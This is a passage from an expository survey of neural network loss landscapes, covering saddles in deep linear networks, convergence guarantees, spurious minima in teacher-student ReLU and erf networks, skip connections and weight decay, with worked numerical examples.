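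Kawaguchi showed that this is the general pattern. With one hidden layer every saddle is strict, and with two or more hidden layers flat saddles exist. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) used the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices to determine exactly which saddles are flat. At every flat saddle, the network computes the best possible map of some rank below r. If the network in the example had several hidden layers with a narrowest width of two, its flat saddles could therefore have only two possible values of excess loss, 30 (nothing learned) and 14 (only the strongest component learned). All saddles that keep the wrong components are strict.

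Achour and colleagues also trained five-layer linear networks with the Adam optimiser from points near a saddle, at a distance of about a tenth of the saddle's norm. Adam soon left strict saddles, but near flat ones the loss usually stayed on a plateau for many epochs. Someone watching only the loss could mistake such a plateau for a minimum.

### Guarantees for gradient descent

The landscape alone does not determine where training ends, so most results analyze the path the weights take during training. With one hidden layer, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, under mild conditions. According to Achour and colleagues, *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proved that in deeper networks the flow almost surely reaches a linear map with the lowest loss among maps of some rank. That rank may be lower than the maximum the network allows, in which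 case the endpoint is a saddle.

Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent converges to the global minimum for any depth, with the excess loss shrinking by a constant factor per step. The proof requires whitened data and no hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output. At initialization, neighbouring layers must be nearly balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} ≈ W_jW_jᵀ, which small random weights satisfy. The initial loss must also be lower than the loss of any matrix without full rank.

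The condition on the loss is strict. In the scalar example, it requires the initial product to lie strictly between 0 and 2, which holds for about half of all small random starts. For the 4 × 4 matrix with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, the initial product must lie within a distance of 1 of the target. The zero matrix is at distance √30, or about 5.5, so small random starts fail the condition. For two layers, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) removes the limit on the initial loss, but requires a sufficiently small step size and a different condition on the starting weights, a positive "support gap".

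Depth can also make training extremely slow. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks of width one, where the loss depends on a product of k single weights. Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other k − 1. If the weights start as independent standard Gaussians, the average absolute value of each is below 0.8, so with 50 layers the expected size of that product is below 0.00002. Shamir proved that the gradient also stays tiny throughout a region around the start. With probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent then needs a number of steps exponential in k to get near the minimum for targets such as −1. Starting all weights near 1 does not help with such a target, because they shrink together and stall near zero until one turns negative. An upper bound on the number of steps,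 also exponential in k, nearly matches the lower bound, and experiments with 25 × 25 matrices suggested that the slowdown is not limited to width one.

Width can remove the slowdown. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves convergence in polynomial time from random starts if the layers are wide enough. The necessary width grows linearly with depth for Gaussian weights, but Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) showed in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that it does not depend on depth if the initial matrices are orthogonal. A wide linear network still computes a linear map, so the extra width does not let it interpolate data that no linear map fits.

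*Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that training four square layers from a small Gaussian initialization converges in polynomial time without large width. The result requires a penalty on imbalance between layers and a target whose singular values are all equal. Training succeeds with high probability when the weights are complex, but the guarantee covers only about half of initializations when they are real. When the layers are exactly balanced, the determinant of their product cannot change sign under gradient flow, so an initialization with the wrong sign ends at a saddle.

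The guarantees for SGD are weaker still. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, proved that SGD with suitably shrinking steps almost surely converges to the set of stationary points from any start, which is global convergence in Zangwill's sense. To keep the weights bounded, they add the penalty λ(½‖w‖²)^β to the loss, with β at least the number of layers. With two layers, this penalty grows at least with the fourth power of the weights, faster than ordinary weight decay. Whether the result holds without a penalty is still open.

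### Learning one component at a time

From small starting weights, gradient descent on a linear network typically moves from one saddle to the next, which is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss stays flat near the origin, drops as the network learns the strongest component, and flattens again. In the example, the excess loss goes from 30 to 14 and then to 5, and it can't go lower because the hidden layer has only two neurons.

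For two layers there is an exact formula. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate it for balanced weights aligned with the components of the target. If u is the learned amount of a component of strength s, gradient flow on half the squared error gives

du/dt = 2(s − u)u.

A component's learned strength u grows exponentially at first and levels off at its full strength s. Starting from u = 0.001, a component of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and one of strength 1 at time 3.45. Starting from u = 0.000001, these times are 1.90 and 6.91, so a smaller start lengthens the plateau between them. Large starts remove this pattern of learning components one at a time. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a five-layer example in which the singular values were learned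 one by one from a small start but not from a large one.

Corlouer and colleagues studied the effect of SGD noise by modelling SGD as gradient flow with noise that depends on the current weights. The noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned that component, then decays if the labels contain no noise. The network learns components in the same order as it would without SGD noise, though each takes longer. The derivation assumes balanced and aligned weights, but experiments without these properties gave qualitatively similar results.

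Saddle-to-saddle dynamics have been fully proved in fewer cases. According to *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025), full proofs existed for networks with diagonal weight matrices and, under assumptions on the data, for two-layer networks, while the pattern was a conjecture for wider classes. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) derives the pattern for a two-layer factorisation, but the proof requires a full-rank starting matrix, which is impossible with a narrow hidden layer.

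### Why the proof stops at nonlinear networks

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness makes the network linear again. In a real ReLU network, however, the inputs and weights determine which neurons are active.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, explain why deep linear networks can avoid bad local minima. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can represent every matrix of the right shape. These matrices form a convex set, on which a convex loss has no bad local minima, and splitting the matrix into layers adds only saddles. With a narrower hidden layer, the set is no longer convex. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) have rank 1, but their average has rank 2.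 The squared loss still has no bad local minima because of special geometric properties of low-rank matrices, but other smooth convex losses can have many.

A nonlinear network generally has neither advantage. A single ReLU neuron can compute max(x, 0) or max(−x, 0), but their average, |x|/2, takes two neurons, so the set of functions the network can represent is not convex. On a fixed data set this can leave bad local minima, as it did for the neuron (ux + v)². The set of possible outputs becomes convex once the network is large enough to produce every list of outputs, but such a network can interpolate the data. Below that size, even slight nonlinearity can create bad minima, as the title of *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) states.

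## A student network learning from a teacher network

When a nonlinear network can't interpolate its data, the minimum loss is usually unknown. Theorists avoid this problem by using a teacher network with M hidden neurons to generate the labels for a student network with K hidden neurons. Both networks have a single output, so M no longer denotes the number of outputs, and K now denotes a width rather than a kernel matrix. If K is at least M, the student can copy the teacher and the minimum loss is zero, so any run that stops above zero has failed to find a global minimum.

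In the most studied version, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the student minimises the population loss. Neither network has biases, and all output weights equal 1, so the teacher computes

ReLU(v₁·x) + … + ReLU(v_M·x).

The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Because the data are unlimited, the full-rank argument fails at every width, even when the student can match the teacher exactly.

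The loss also has an exact formula. For Gaussian x, the average product of two ReLU neurons with weight vectors w and v at an angle θ is

(‖w‖‖v‖/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

For unit vectors this is 0.5 if they coincide, 0.16 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Expanding the square in the loss gives a finite sum of such terms, so researchers can compute the loss and its gradient without sampling data. For the ReLU model, the loss values below are half the average squared error.

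### A computer-assisted proof of bad minima

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this problem has spurious minima, which several researchers had hoped to rule out. They had no formula for the stationary points, so they used gradient descent to find candidates and then proved that an actual local minimum lies close to each one.

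1. Gradient descent runs until the gradient is tiny, at most 10⁻⁹ for each neuron.
2. A computer program bounds three quantities. The gradient at the candidate has length at most ε, the curvature there is at least λ in every direction, and the third derivative nearby is at most B.
3. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε). For a suitable small t this is positive, so the loss on a small sphere around the candidate is higher than at its centre. The lowest point inside the sphere must therefore be a local minimum.
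4. The loss can't change much within so small a sphere. If it is well above zero at the candidate, it is above zero at the minimum too, and the minimum is spurious.

Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with arithmetic of guaranteed precision, because rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic would leave a gap in the proof. For M = K = 6, they showed that the curvature was at least 0.0047 in every direction, that the true minimum lay within about 10⁻⁷ of the candidate, and that the loss at that minimum was at least 0.025.

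The theorem covers M = K from 6 to 20 and most pairs with K = M + 1 from M = 8 to M = 19. It also holds in any higher input dimension. If the dimension is high enough, it holds for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. Gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum with fewer than six neurons.

Gradient descent reached these minima more often as the networks grew. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times for each network size from standard random starts. With M = K, where the student is just wide enough for a perfect fit, 0.3 per cent of runs ended in a verified bad minimum at six neurons, 34.6 per cent at ten, 80.3 per cent at fifteen and 94 per cent at twenty.

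The losses at these minima are small, however. For M = 6, a student that always outputs the teacher's average has a loss of 1.02, so a minimum with a loss of 0.025 leaves about 2.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. For M = 20, the bad minima have an average loss of 0.033, which leaves about 1 per cent unexplained. These minima may be good enough for prediction, but not for recovering the teacher's neurons.

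### One neuron pointing the wrong way

Three of the 1,000 runs at M = K = 6 got stuck, all at the same point up to reordering. At that point, five student neurons are near copies of v₂ to v₆, each with a weight of 0.987 along its own teacher vector and 0.308 along v₁. The sixth should copy v₁ but points away from it, with a weight of −0.60 along v₁.

The leaning follows from the identity

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

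Reversing a neuron replaces z by −z, which leaves |z| unchanged and flips the sign of the linear part. A student with five perfect copies and one exactly reversed neuron would therefore differ from the teacher only by the linear function v₁·x, and its loss would be 0.5. The five copies can supply most of this missing function by tilting towards v₁. They contribute 5 × 0.308 = 1.54 along v₁ and the reversed neuron subtracts 0.60, leaving 0.94, compared with 1 for the teacher. The loss drops to 0.025, of which about 0.0005 comes from the linear part and the rest from the |z| terms, which the tilting has distorted.

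Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found the same mechanism at larger sizes. They call a student neuron anti-aligned if it points away from its teacher neuron. The aligned neurons adjust until they cancel the error it causes. The gradient is then zero, and the anti-aligned neuron does not turn back, since turning alone would undo the cancellation. The aligned neurons must compensate for more error as more neurons become anti-aligned, and beyond some number of anti-aligned neurons the arrangement is no longer stable.

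To find all such arrangements, Huang and colleagues replaced the weights with their overlaps, the inner products between pairs of student vectors and between student and teacher vectors. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the overlaps, and so does how the overlaps change under gradient flow. For M = K = 17 there are 442 overlaps, whatever the input dimension, while a student with 784-dimensional inputs has 13,328 weights.

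They then assumed that neurons of the same kind behave alike. If k₁ neurons are anti-aligned and the rest are aligned, every overlap takes one of 11 values, and the stationarity condition becomes 11 equations in 11 unknowns. Solving these numerically for each k₁ gives a family of minima with its own loss level. In simulations, the final losses clustered sharply at the predicted levels. The equations for the overlaps are exact, but the assumption that neurons of the same kind behave alike comes from simulated minima, so the results are strong numerical evidence that the list of minima is complete, but not a proof.

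Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field had found the same patterns through symmetry. Reordering the teacher's neurons does not change what the teacher computes, so reordering the teacher directions and the student neurons together leaves the loss unchanged. For M = 6, all 720 such reorderings leave the perfect copy unchanged, and the 120 that keep the first neuron in place leave the bad minimum above unchanged. In 2019 Arjevani and Field called this pattern the principle of least symmetry breaking, meaning that spurious minima lose only a little of the global minimum's symmetry. In Huang and colleagues' families, the remaining symmetries are the reorderings that shuffle the anti-aligned neurons among themselves and the aligned ones among themselves.

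Symmetry also allows proofs for network sizes that no one has checked by computer. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, proved that the model has infinite families of spurious minima and derived formulas for the curvatures at these minima. They found marked differences between two types of minima and suggested that extra neurons may remove each type in a different way. They continued this work in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021).

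### Adding neurons to the student

In this literature, a student with more neurons than its teacher (K > M) is often called over-parameterised. With K = M + 1, Safran and Shamir found bad minima in 0.1 per cent of runs at M = 8 and 49.1 per cent at M = 19, well below the rates for equal widths. With K ≥ M + 2, they found none up to K = 20.

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) shows that adding neurons to the student can make the loss non-convex around the global minima. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher (K = M), there are M! global minima, one for each way of matching student neurons to teacher neurons, and the loss is strongly convex close to each. With one extra student neuron (K = M + 1), two student neurons can share a teacher neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form lines. Tilting the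 two sharing neurons by small amounts in opposite directions leaves their sum unchanged and hardly changes the loss. As a result, the loss is not convex even very close to a global minimum, and the PL inequality fails there too.

Extra neurons help by turning bad minima of the narrower student into saddles. Splitting one neuron w at such a minimum into two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the network's function unchanged and the gradient at zero. But the two neurons can now move in opposite directions. When they do so with their sum fixed, a term that penalised any movement of the single neuron vanishes to second order. The remaining terms have negative curvature in some direction.

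Safran and colleagues proved that every bad minimum with K ≤ M has at least one neuron with this property, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most M. At the six-neuron minimum above, the lengths add up to 5.98. The researchers could not prove the length condition in general, but every minimum they found for M = K between 6 and 100 satisfied it, and splitting any neuron at these minima gave a saddle.

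The theorem does not rule out bad minima that exist only in the wider network, and Huang and colleagues found some. They started 10,000 runs for each of three student widths, all with M = 17, and sorted the results by the number of anti-aligned neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
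| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one extra neuron eliminates the family of minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, but families with two or more remain. About 19 per cent of the runs at K = 18 fall outside these rows. Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six anti-aligned neurons at that width, which probably account for much of that 19 per cent. At K = 19, about one run in 280 still failed, so Safran and Shamir saw no failures with two extra neurons because they did fewer runs or used different starting weights, not because there were no bad minima.

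The exact success rates are uncertain. In a second tally of 10,000 runs by the same researchers, plain gradient descent succeeded in 64.18 per cent of runs at K = 18 and only 77.50 per cent at K = 19. The researchers write that nearly all runs with one extra neuron reached zero loss, but neither tally supports this. When the output weights were trained as well, the rates for the three widths were 13.24, 67.91 and 99.48 per cent, so a student of the same width as the teacher still failed in most runs.

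The surviving minima are not just minima of the smaller network with an idle neuron added, as Safran and Shamir's smallest verified example with an extra neuron (M = 8, K = 9) shows. Seven student neurons each nearly copy one teacher neuron but also lean towards the eighth teacher vector. The other two have weights of −0.19 and −0.49 along that vector and point in different directions, so they are not two parts of one split neuron.

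Extra neurons also help only if training can shrink them to zero. Huang and colleagues prevented this by keeping every student vector at a fixed length. With K = 19 and M = 17, the best loss they found was 0.355, far above the losses at the ordinary bad minima.

If the teacher's vectors are not perpendicular, widening the student may not remove every spurious minimum, however wide it gets. Arjevani and Field's *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) showed that widening turns only some spurious minima into saddles. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (2026), Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues constructed an example in which one survives at every width. The inputs have two dimensions, and the teacher has three neurons pointing at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. A student with three neurons has a strict spurious minimum. One of its neurons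 can be split into any number of parallel copies without creating a direction that lowers the loss, because rotating the copies apart raises the loss. Wider students therefore also have a spurious minimum, where they compute the same function as the three-neuron student.

### A linear skip connection

A skip connection is a possible remedy other than width. It carries the input directly to the output, so the network computes b·x plus the sum of its neurons, with b learned. Since ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, reversing a neuron changes only its linear part, and b can correct for this.

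Zimmermann and colleagues showed that with Gaussian inputs the loss of such a network splits into two parts. One is the squared distance between b and its ideal value for the current neurons, which is convex in b. The other is the loss of a network with activation ½|z|, in which a vector and its opposite give the same output. Any bad minima of the full loss come from this second part.

Their main theorem concerns planar teachers, whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, although the input may have any dimension. If the teacher's output weights are positive and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss. The theorem covers the three-neuron teacher above, which traps a plain student of any width.

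The proof first shows that at a bad minimum all active student neurons lie in the teacher's plane. Each neuron then corresponds to a line through the origin, and both networks' lines can be marked on a circle. At a bad minimum the student's and teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the two networks have the same number of neurons, an alternating arrangement always has a direction of negative curvature, so it is not a minimum. Language models generated much of the proof, and the researchers checked the results in the proof assistant Lean.

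The theorem does not cover the perpendicular teachers of Safran and Shamir with six or more neurons, because those teachers span at least six dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds there too, but their argument depends on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem also does not rule out bad minima where some student output weights are negative. It describes only the loss landscape and does not imply that gradient descent converges.

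### A student narrower than its teacher

If K < M, no perfect fit exists, so the minimum loss is positive and has to be found. Şimşek and colleagues studied this case for the activation erf, a smooth S-shaped function, with trainable output weights and a teacher whose neurons have perpendicular unit weight vectors. Losses here are the full average squared error.

A student with one neuron can be solved exactly. Its best weight vector points along the average of the teacher's vectors and has length 1/√(2M − 1), and its output weight is M. The remaining loss is

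L(M) = M/3 − (2M²/π) arcsin(1/(2M)).

This gives 0 for M = 1, 0.023 for M = 2 and 0.072 for M = 5. The total to be explained is M/3, so one neuron can replace five and leave only about 4 per cent unexplained. This is possible because erf is almost linear for small inputs, and a sum of nearly linear functions is nearly linear too.

With more student neurons, one can divide the teacher's neurons into groups and let each student neuron imitate one group. A student neuron copies its teacher neuron if the group has only one, and averages the group otherwise. Şimşek and colleagues proved that every such copy-average arrangement is a stationary point. In their proof, the average product of two erf neurons with perpendicular weights is zero because erf is odd (erf(−z) = −erf(z)). The groups therefore do not interact, and each can be solved as a one-neuron problem.

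They also proved that the loss is lowest when K − 1 of the student's K neurons each copy a different teacher neuron and the last one averages the rest. With eight teacher neurons and four student neurons, copying four and ignoring the other four leaves a loss of 4/3. Having each student neuron average two teacher neurons leaves 4 × 0.023 ≈ 0.093. Copying three and using the fourth student neuron to average the remaining five gives the lowest loss, 0.072.

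The theorem compares copy-average arrangements only with one another, and other stationary points may have lower losses. Şimşek and colleagues therefore ran gradient flow from 20 random starts at each of many network sizes and found that the outcome depended on the ratio K/M.

- Below about 0.46, every run ended at the best copy-average point.
- Between about 0.46 and 0.6, some runs ended there and others ended near a point at which each student neuron roughly copies a different teacher neuron.
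- Above about 0.6, every run ended at a rough-copy point. Up to about 0.75 these points have a higher loss than the best copy-average point, and beyond that a slightly lower one.

For K/M between 0.6 and 0.75, gradient flow missed the global minimum from every starting point, since a known weight setting has a lower loss. A student with 12 neurons and a teacher with 18 fall in this range. One can rarely show that a network too small for a perfect fit has missed its global minimum, and here only the formula for the copy-average loss allows it. A final loss below the formula's value would not show whether the network had reached the global minimum.

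If a student copied all but one teacher neuron exactly, its loss would be 1/3, but the loss at the copy-average point is only 0.023. A rough-copy point can therefore do better only if its small deviations from exact copying recover nearly all of the missing neuron's contribution. This resembles the leaning in the ReLU network, where the other neurons also combine to supply a missing, mostly linear function. As the widths grow with M − K fixed, the copy-average point changes from a minimum to a saddle, which helps explain why gradient flow leaves it.

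Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that for small enough K/M the best copy-average point is the global minimum. If so, the minimum loss is exactly L(M − K + 1), and one could judge a run by its final loss, as one can for a linear network. They found similar solutions for ReLU students, in which K − 1 neurons nearly copy teacher neurons and one nearly averages the rest, but only in simulations. Copy-average points are generally not stationary for activations other than erf.

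### Bounded data and structured teachers

Gaussian inputs make these results possible. Their distribution is the same in every direction, so the loss depends only on the lengths of the student's and teacher's weight vectors and the angles between them. Unlike real data sets, Gaussian inputs are also unbounded.

An analysis that assumes an input distribution with no edge misses one kind of failure. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students with biases on finite samples. A ReLU neuron with a bias switches on at a threshold some distance from the origin. If training pushes that threshold beyond all the data, the neuron is either zero on every example or linear on every example, and they call it out of bounds. A neuron that is zero on every example gets no gradient, so it stays where it is.

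Unlimited Gaussian data always includes some inputs beyond the threshold. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that, with such data, one student neuron learning from one teacher neuron has no spurious minimum if the output weight is always at its best value. On some paths, the threshold moves far out before it returns. Only about one input in 3.5 million lies beyond a threshold at five standard deviations, so a sample of a million would probably contain none, and the neuron would then never come back. In their runs on finite data with ordinary gradient flow, neurons that started at a large angle to the teacher neuron often went out of bounds, and no neuron that started with the wrong output sign matched its teacher.

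Training success also depends on the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three kinds. In the first, the weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half the output weights are negative. In the second, the vectors are random and there are no biases, as most theory assumes. In the third, all vectors lie within a narrow cone and all output weights are positive. In almost every setting, students of equal width reached the global minimum most often with the spread-out teachers of the first kind and least often with the narrow-cone teachers. Failures with narrow-cone teachers mostly involved neurons going out of bounds, while failures with spread-out teachers were more often bad minima with all neurons still in bounds, of the sort that the Gaussian theory describes.

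Sandbrink and colleagues therefore trained the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly. Fewer neurons went out of bounds, and more students succeeded. Switching from gradient flow to the Adam optimiser did not help.

Some conclusions carry over from unlimited to finite data. Huang and colleagues showed that SGD with a fresh example at every step follows the same flow as gradient descent if the step size shrinks as the input dimension grows, so the same minima attract it. Zimmermann and colleagues extended their skip-connection theorem to samples with exact teacher labels. For any radius r, if the sample resembles the Gaussian distribution closely enough, every point with the lowest loss within distance r has zero loss on the sample. How close the resemblance must be depends on r, and minima with nonzero loss may still exist in smaller basins.

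The teacher-student model also assumes that a small network produced the labels, without noise. For real data, no such network is known, and the minimum loss may be positive for a student of any practical width. The loss landscape on a finite sample can also be much worse than that of the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs. Safran and Shamir note that it is easy to construct data sets on which even a single neuron has many spurious minima.

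## A small ReLU network fitted to a fixed data set

Bad local minima can also occur on a finite data set, without Gaussian inputs or a teacher network. A ReLU network can place all its bends outside the data, so that it computes a straight line on the examples. Small changes to the weights then only change which line it computes. Weights that give the best-fitting line are therefore a local minimum, however well the network could fit the data with its bends elsewhere.

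### Nine points and seven parameters

Take the nine inputs x = −4, −3, …, 4 with targets y = |x|, and a network with two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c.

The network has seven parameters for nine equations, so it is under-parameterised. It can still fit these particular targets exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the minimum loss is zero. Losses in this section are total squared errors.

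Now raise both hidden biases from 0 to 5:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 5) + ReLU(5 − x) + c.

Between −4 and 4 both neurons receive positive inputs and pass them on unchanged, so the network outputs 10 + c at every data point. The best constant output is the average target, 2.22, which requires c = −7.78 and gives a loss of 15.56. This is a local minimum.

1. The smallest input to either neuron on the data is 1, so both neurons stay active on all nine points after any small enough change to the weights.
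2. While both are active, the network computes the straight line (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x + (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + c).
3. No straight line has a loss below 15.56. The best one is flat because the data are symmetric.

The same loss occurs wherever both neurons are active on all the data, the slope a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is 0 and the height is 2.22. The slope and height conditions are two equations in seven unknowns, so the bad minima form a five-dimensional plateau on which the gradient is zero.

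Suppose both hidden biases equal t, and c takes its best value for each t. As t decreases from 5, the loss stays on the plateau at 15.56 until t = 4, where the neurons begin to switch off at the end points. It then falls to 10 at t = 3, 4.22 at t = 2, 0.89 at t = 1 and zero at t = 0. The loss never rises along this path from the bad minimum to the global one, but gradient descent cannot follow the path from the plateau because the gradient there is zero. Even a run that starts just past the edge of the plateau may not take this path, because that region has its own local minimum with a loss of 7.43, where the network fits both end points exactly and outputs 1.71 on the seven points between them.

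Bad minima can also occur with one neuron inactive on all the data. If the other neuron bends at x = 1.83, the network can output 1.83 up to x = 1 and match the targets exactly from x = 2, with a loss of 10.83. If both neurons are inactive, only c affects the output, and the loss is 15.56 again.

### Data that no affine map fits

Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie showed in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that the example is typical. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons, one output and the squared loss. The activation has two straight pieces that meet at zero, as in the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. The slopes of the pieces must differ, but they can be nearly equal, such as 1 and 1.001. If the inputs are all different and no affine map (a linear map plus a constant) fits the targets, the network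 has infinitely many spurious minima with the same loss as linear regression.

One can construct such a minimum by having one neuron compute the linear regression's prediction plus a constant large enough to keep the sum positive on all the data, and subtracting the constant in the output bias. The other neurons stay active with output weight zero.

Showing that a better setting exists is harder. Yun and colleagues sort the examples by predicted value, cut the list in two, and use two neurons to shift the predictions on either side of the cut in opposite directions. In the earlier four-point example, the best line has a total loss of 1.80. Its predictions are too low by a total of 0.6 for the first two points and too high by the same amount for the last two. Raising the first two predictions by 0.2 each and lowering the last two by 0.2 each reduces the loss to 1.48. The method needs predictions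 that differ, so it fails for the nine points, where the best line is flat. The paper has a separate argument for such cases.

*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) extends the result to any depth and to nearly any sensible differentiable loss. Every hidden layer must have at least two neurons, and every activation function must be a straight line with nonzero slope on some interval and must not be a polynomial. The bad minima then form a set of dimension at least P − d − 1, which is five in the example. The result holds for any number of examples and for a continuous range of inputs, so adding data or neurons does not remove these minima.

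Their proof that a better setting exists uses the universal approximation theorem, by which sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function, so they don't have to construct the setting by hand. For the squared loss, the proof is as follows.

1. One neuron in each layer carries the affine fit. The remaining neurons can add a small multiple of some function g to the output.
2. If the affine fit were a global minimum, adding a small positive or negative multiple of g could never lower the loss. The errors eᵢ would then have to satisfy Σ eᵢg(xᵢ) = 0 for every g that those neurons can compute.
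3. Sums of such functions can approximate any list of values on the data, including the errors themselves. It follows that Σ eᵢ² = 0, so the affine map fits the data exactly, which contradicts the assumption.

In the nine-point example, take g(x) = ReLU(x − 2). Then Σ eᵢg(xᵢ) = −4.33, and adding 0.1g to the flat line lowers the loss from 15.56 to 14.74.

This theorem does not apply when an affine map fits the targets exactly, because the affine fit is then a global minimum. But Christof and Kowalczyk showed that the ReLU's flat piece alone creates bad local minima at any width, unless all targets are equal. At these minima, a whole layer is inactive on the data, and the network outputs the constant that best fits the targets.

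The evidence is thinner for smooth activations such as tanh, which have no straight piece. Yun and colleagues give a single data set of three examples that a network with two hidden neurons can fit exactly, using sigmoid, tanh or any of several other activations. With each of these activations, the network also has a local minimum that is no better than linear regression. *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (Christof, 2020) gives a more general result for the squared loss. If a network has fewer parameters than equations, every weight setting at which it is differentiable is a saddle or a spurious minimum for infinitely many choices of targets. This goes beyond the Jacobian argument, which shows only that the gradient can vanish at a non-zero error. But the targets depend on the weight setting, so the result does not determine how many bad minima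 a given data set has.

### How high the loss is

Christof also showed that, for suitably chosen targets, spurious minima can be arbitrarily bad, both in absolute loss and relative to the best fit. For given targets, the loss at the affine minima equals the loss of linear regression, so a training run that ends below that loss has avoided all of them. It may still have ended in another bad minimum, such as those with losses of 10.83 and 7.43 in the example.

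### Counting activation regions

To estimate how much of weight space belongs to bad minima, theorists divide it into regions within which each neuron is active on a fixed set of examples. With nine data points on a line, a neuron's bend can fall in any of ten places, and the neuron can be active on either side of it. This gives 20 patterns, 18 of them distinct, so two neurons have 324 combinations. In four of these, each neuron is active on either all of the data or none of it. These four regions, 1.2 per cent of the total, contain the minima with a loss of 15.56.

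The regions differ in size, however. With hidden weights and biases drawn from a standard Gaussian, a neuron is active on all nine points if b > 4|w|, which has a probability of 7.8 per cent. The probability of starting in one of the four regions is then 2.4 per cent, twice the fraction of regions they make up. If all biases start at zero, this probability is zero, because every neuron is active on exactly one side of the origin.

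In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) counted regions for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, d inputs and no weight decay. If md is at least n and m is at least of order log(n/(εd)), then in all but a fraction ε of the regions, every differentiable stationary point with non-zero output weights is a global minimum. The proof treats a random activation pattern as a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is very unlikely to be singular, so the Jacobian has full rank in most regions.

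The condition md ≥ n excludes under-parameterised networks. The count also includes activation patterns that no weights can produce, and these are the large majority when n is much larger than d. On the nine points, for example, the count includes 512 patterns per neuron, but only 18 are possible. For one-dimensional inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues counted only the possible patterns, and the required width rose to order n log n.

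### What weight decay changes

Weight decay makes the gradient non-zero on most of these plateaus, but whether it removes the spurious minima in the nine-point example depends on whether the penalty includes the hidden biases. Many practitioners add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and leave all biases free. With this penalty, the point where all four weights are 0, both hidden biases are 1 and c is 2.22 is a local minimum for every λ, because the penalty is zero there and nearby settings still give straight lines. The exact fit has a loss of 4λ, so this minimum is spurious whenever λ is below 3.9.

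This minimum disappears if the penalty includes the hidden biases. Shrinking all hidden parameters together while adjusting c to compensate then lowers the penalty without worsening the fit, until all hidden parameters are zero. From there, if λ is below 7.8, adding a small multiple of ReLU(x) lowers the loss further.

For smooth activations, Christof proved that weight decay does not remove spurious minima in general. With d inputs and more than (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 examples (more than three when d = 1), spurious minima exist for a range of targets and penalty strengths.

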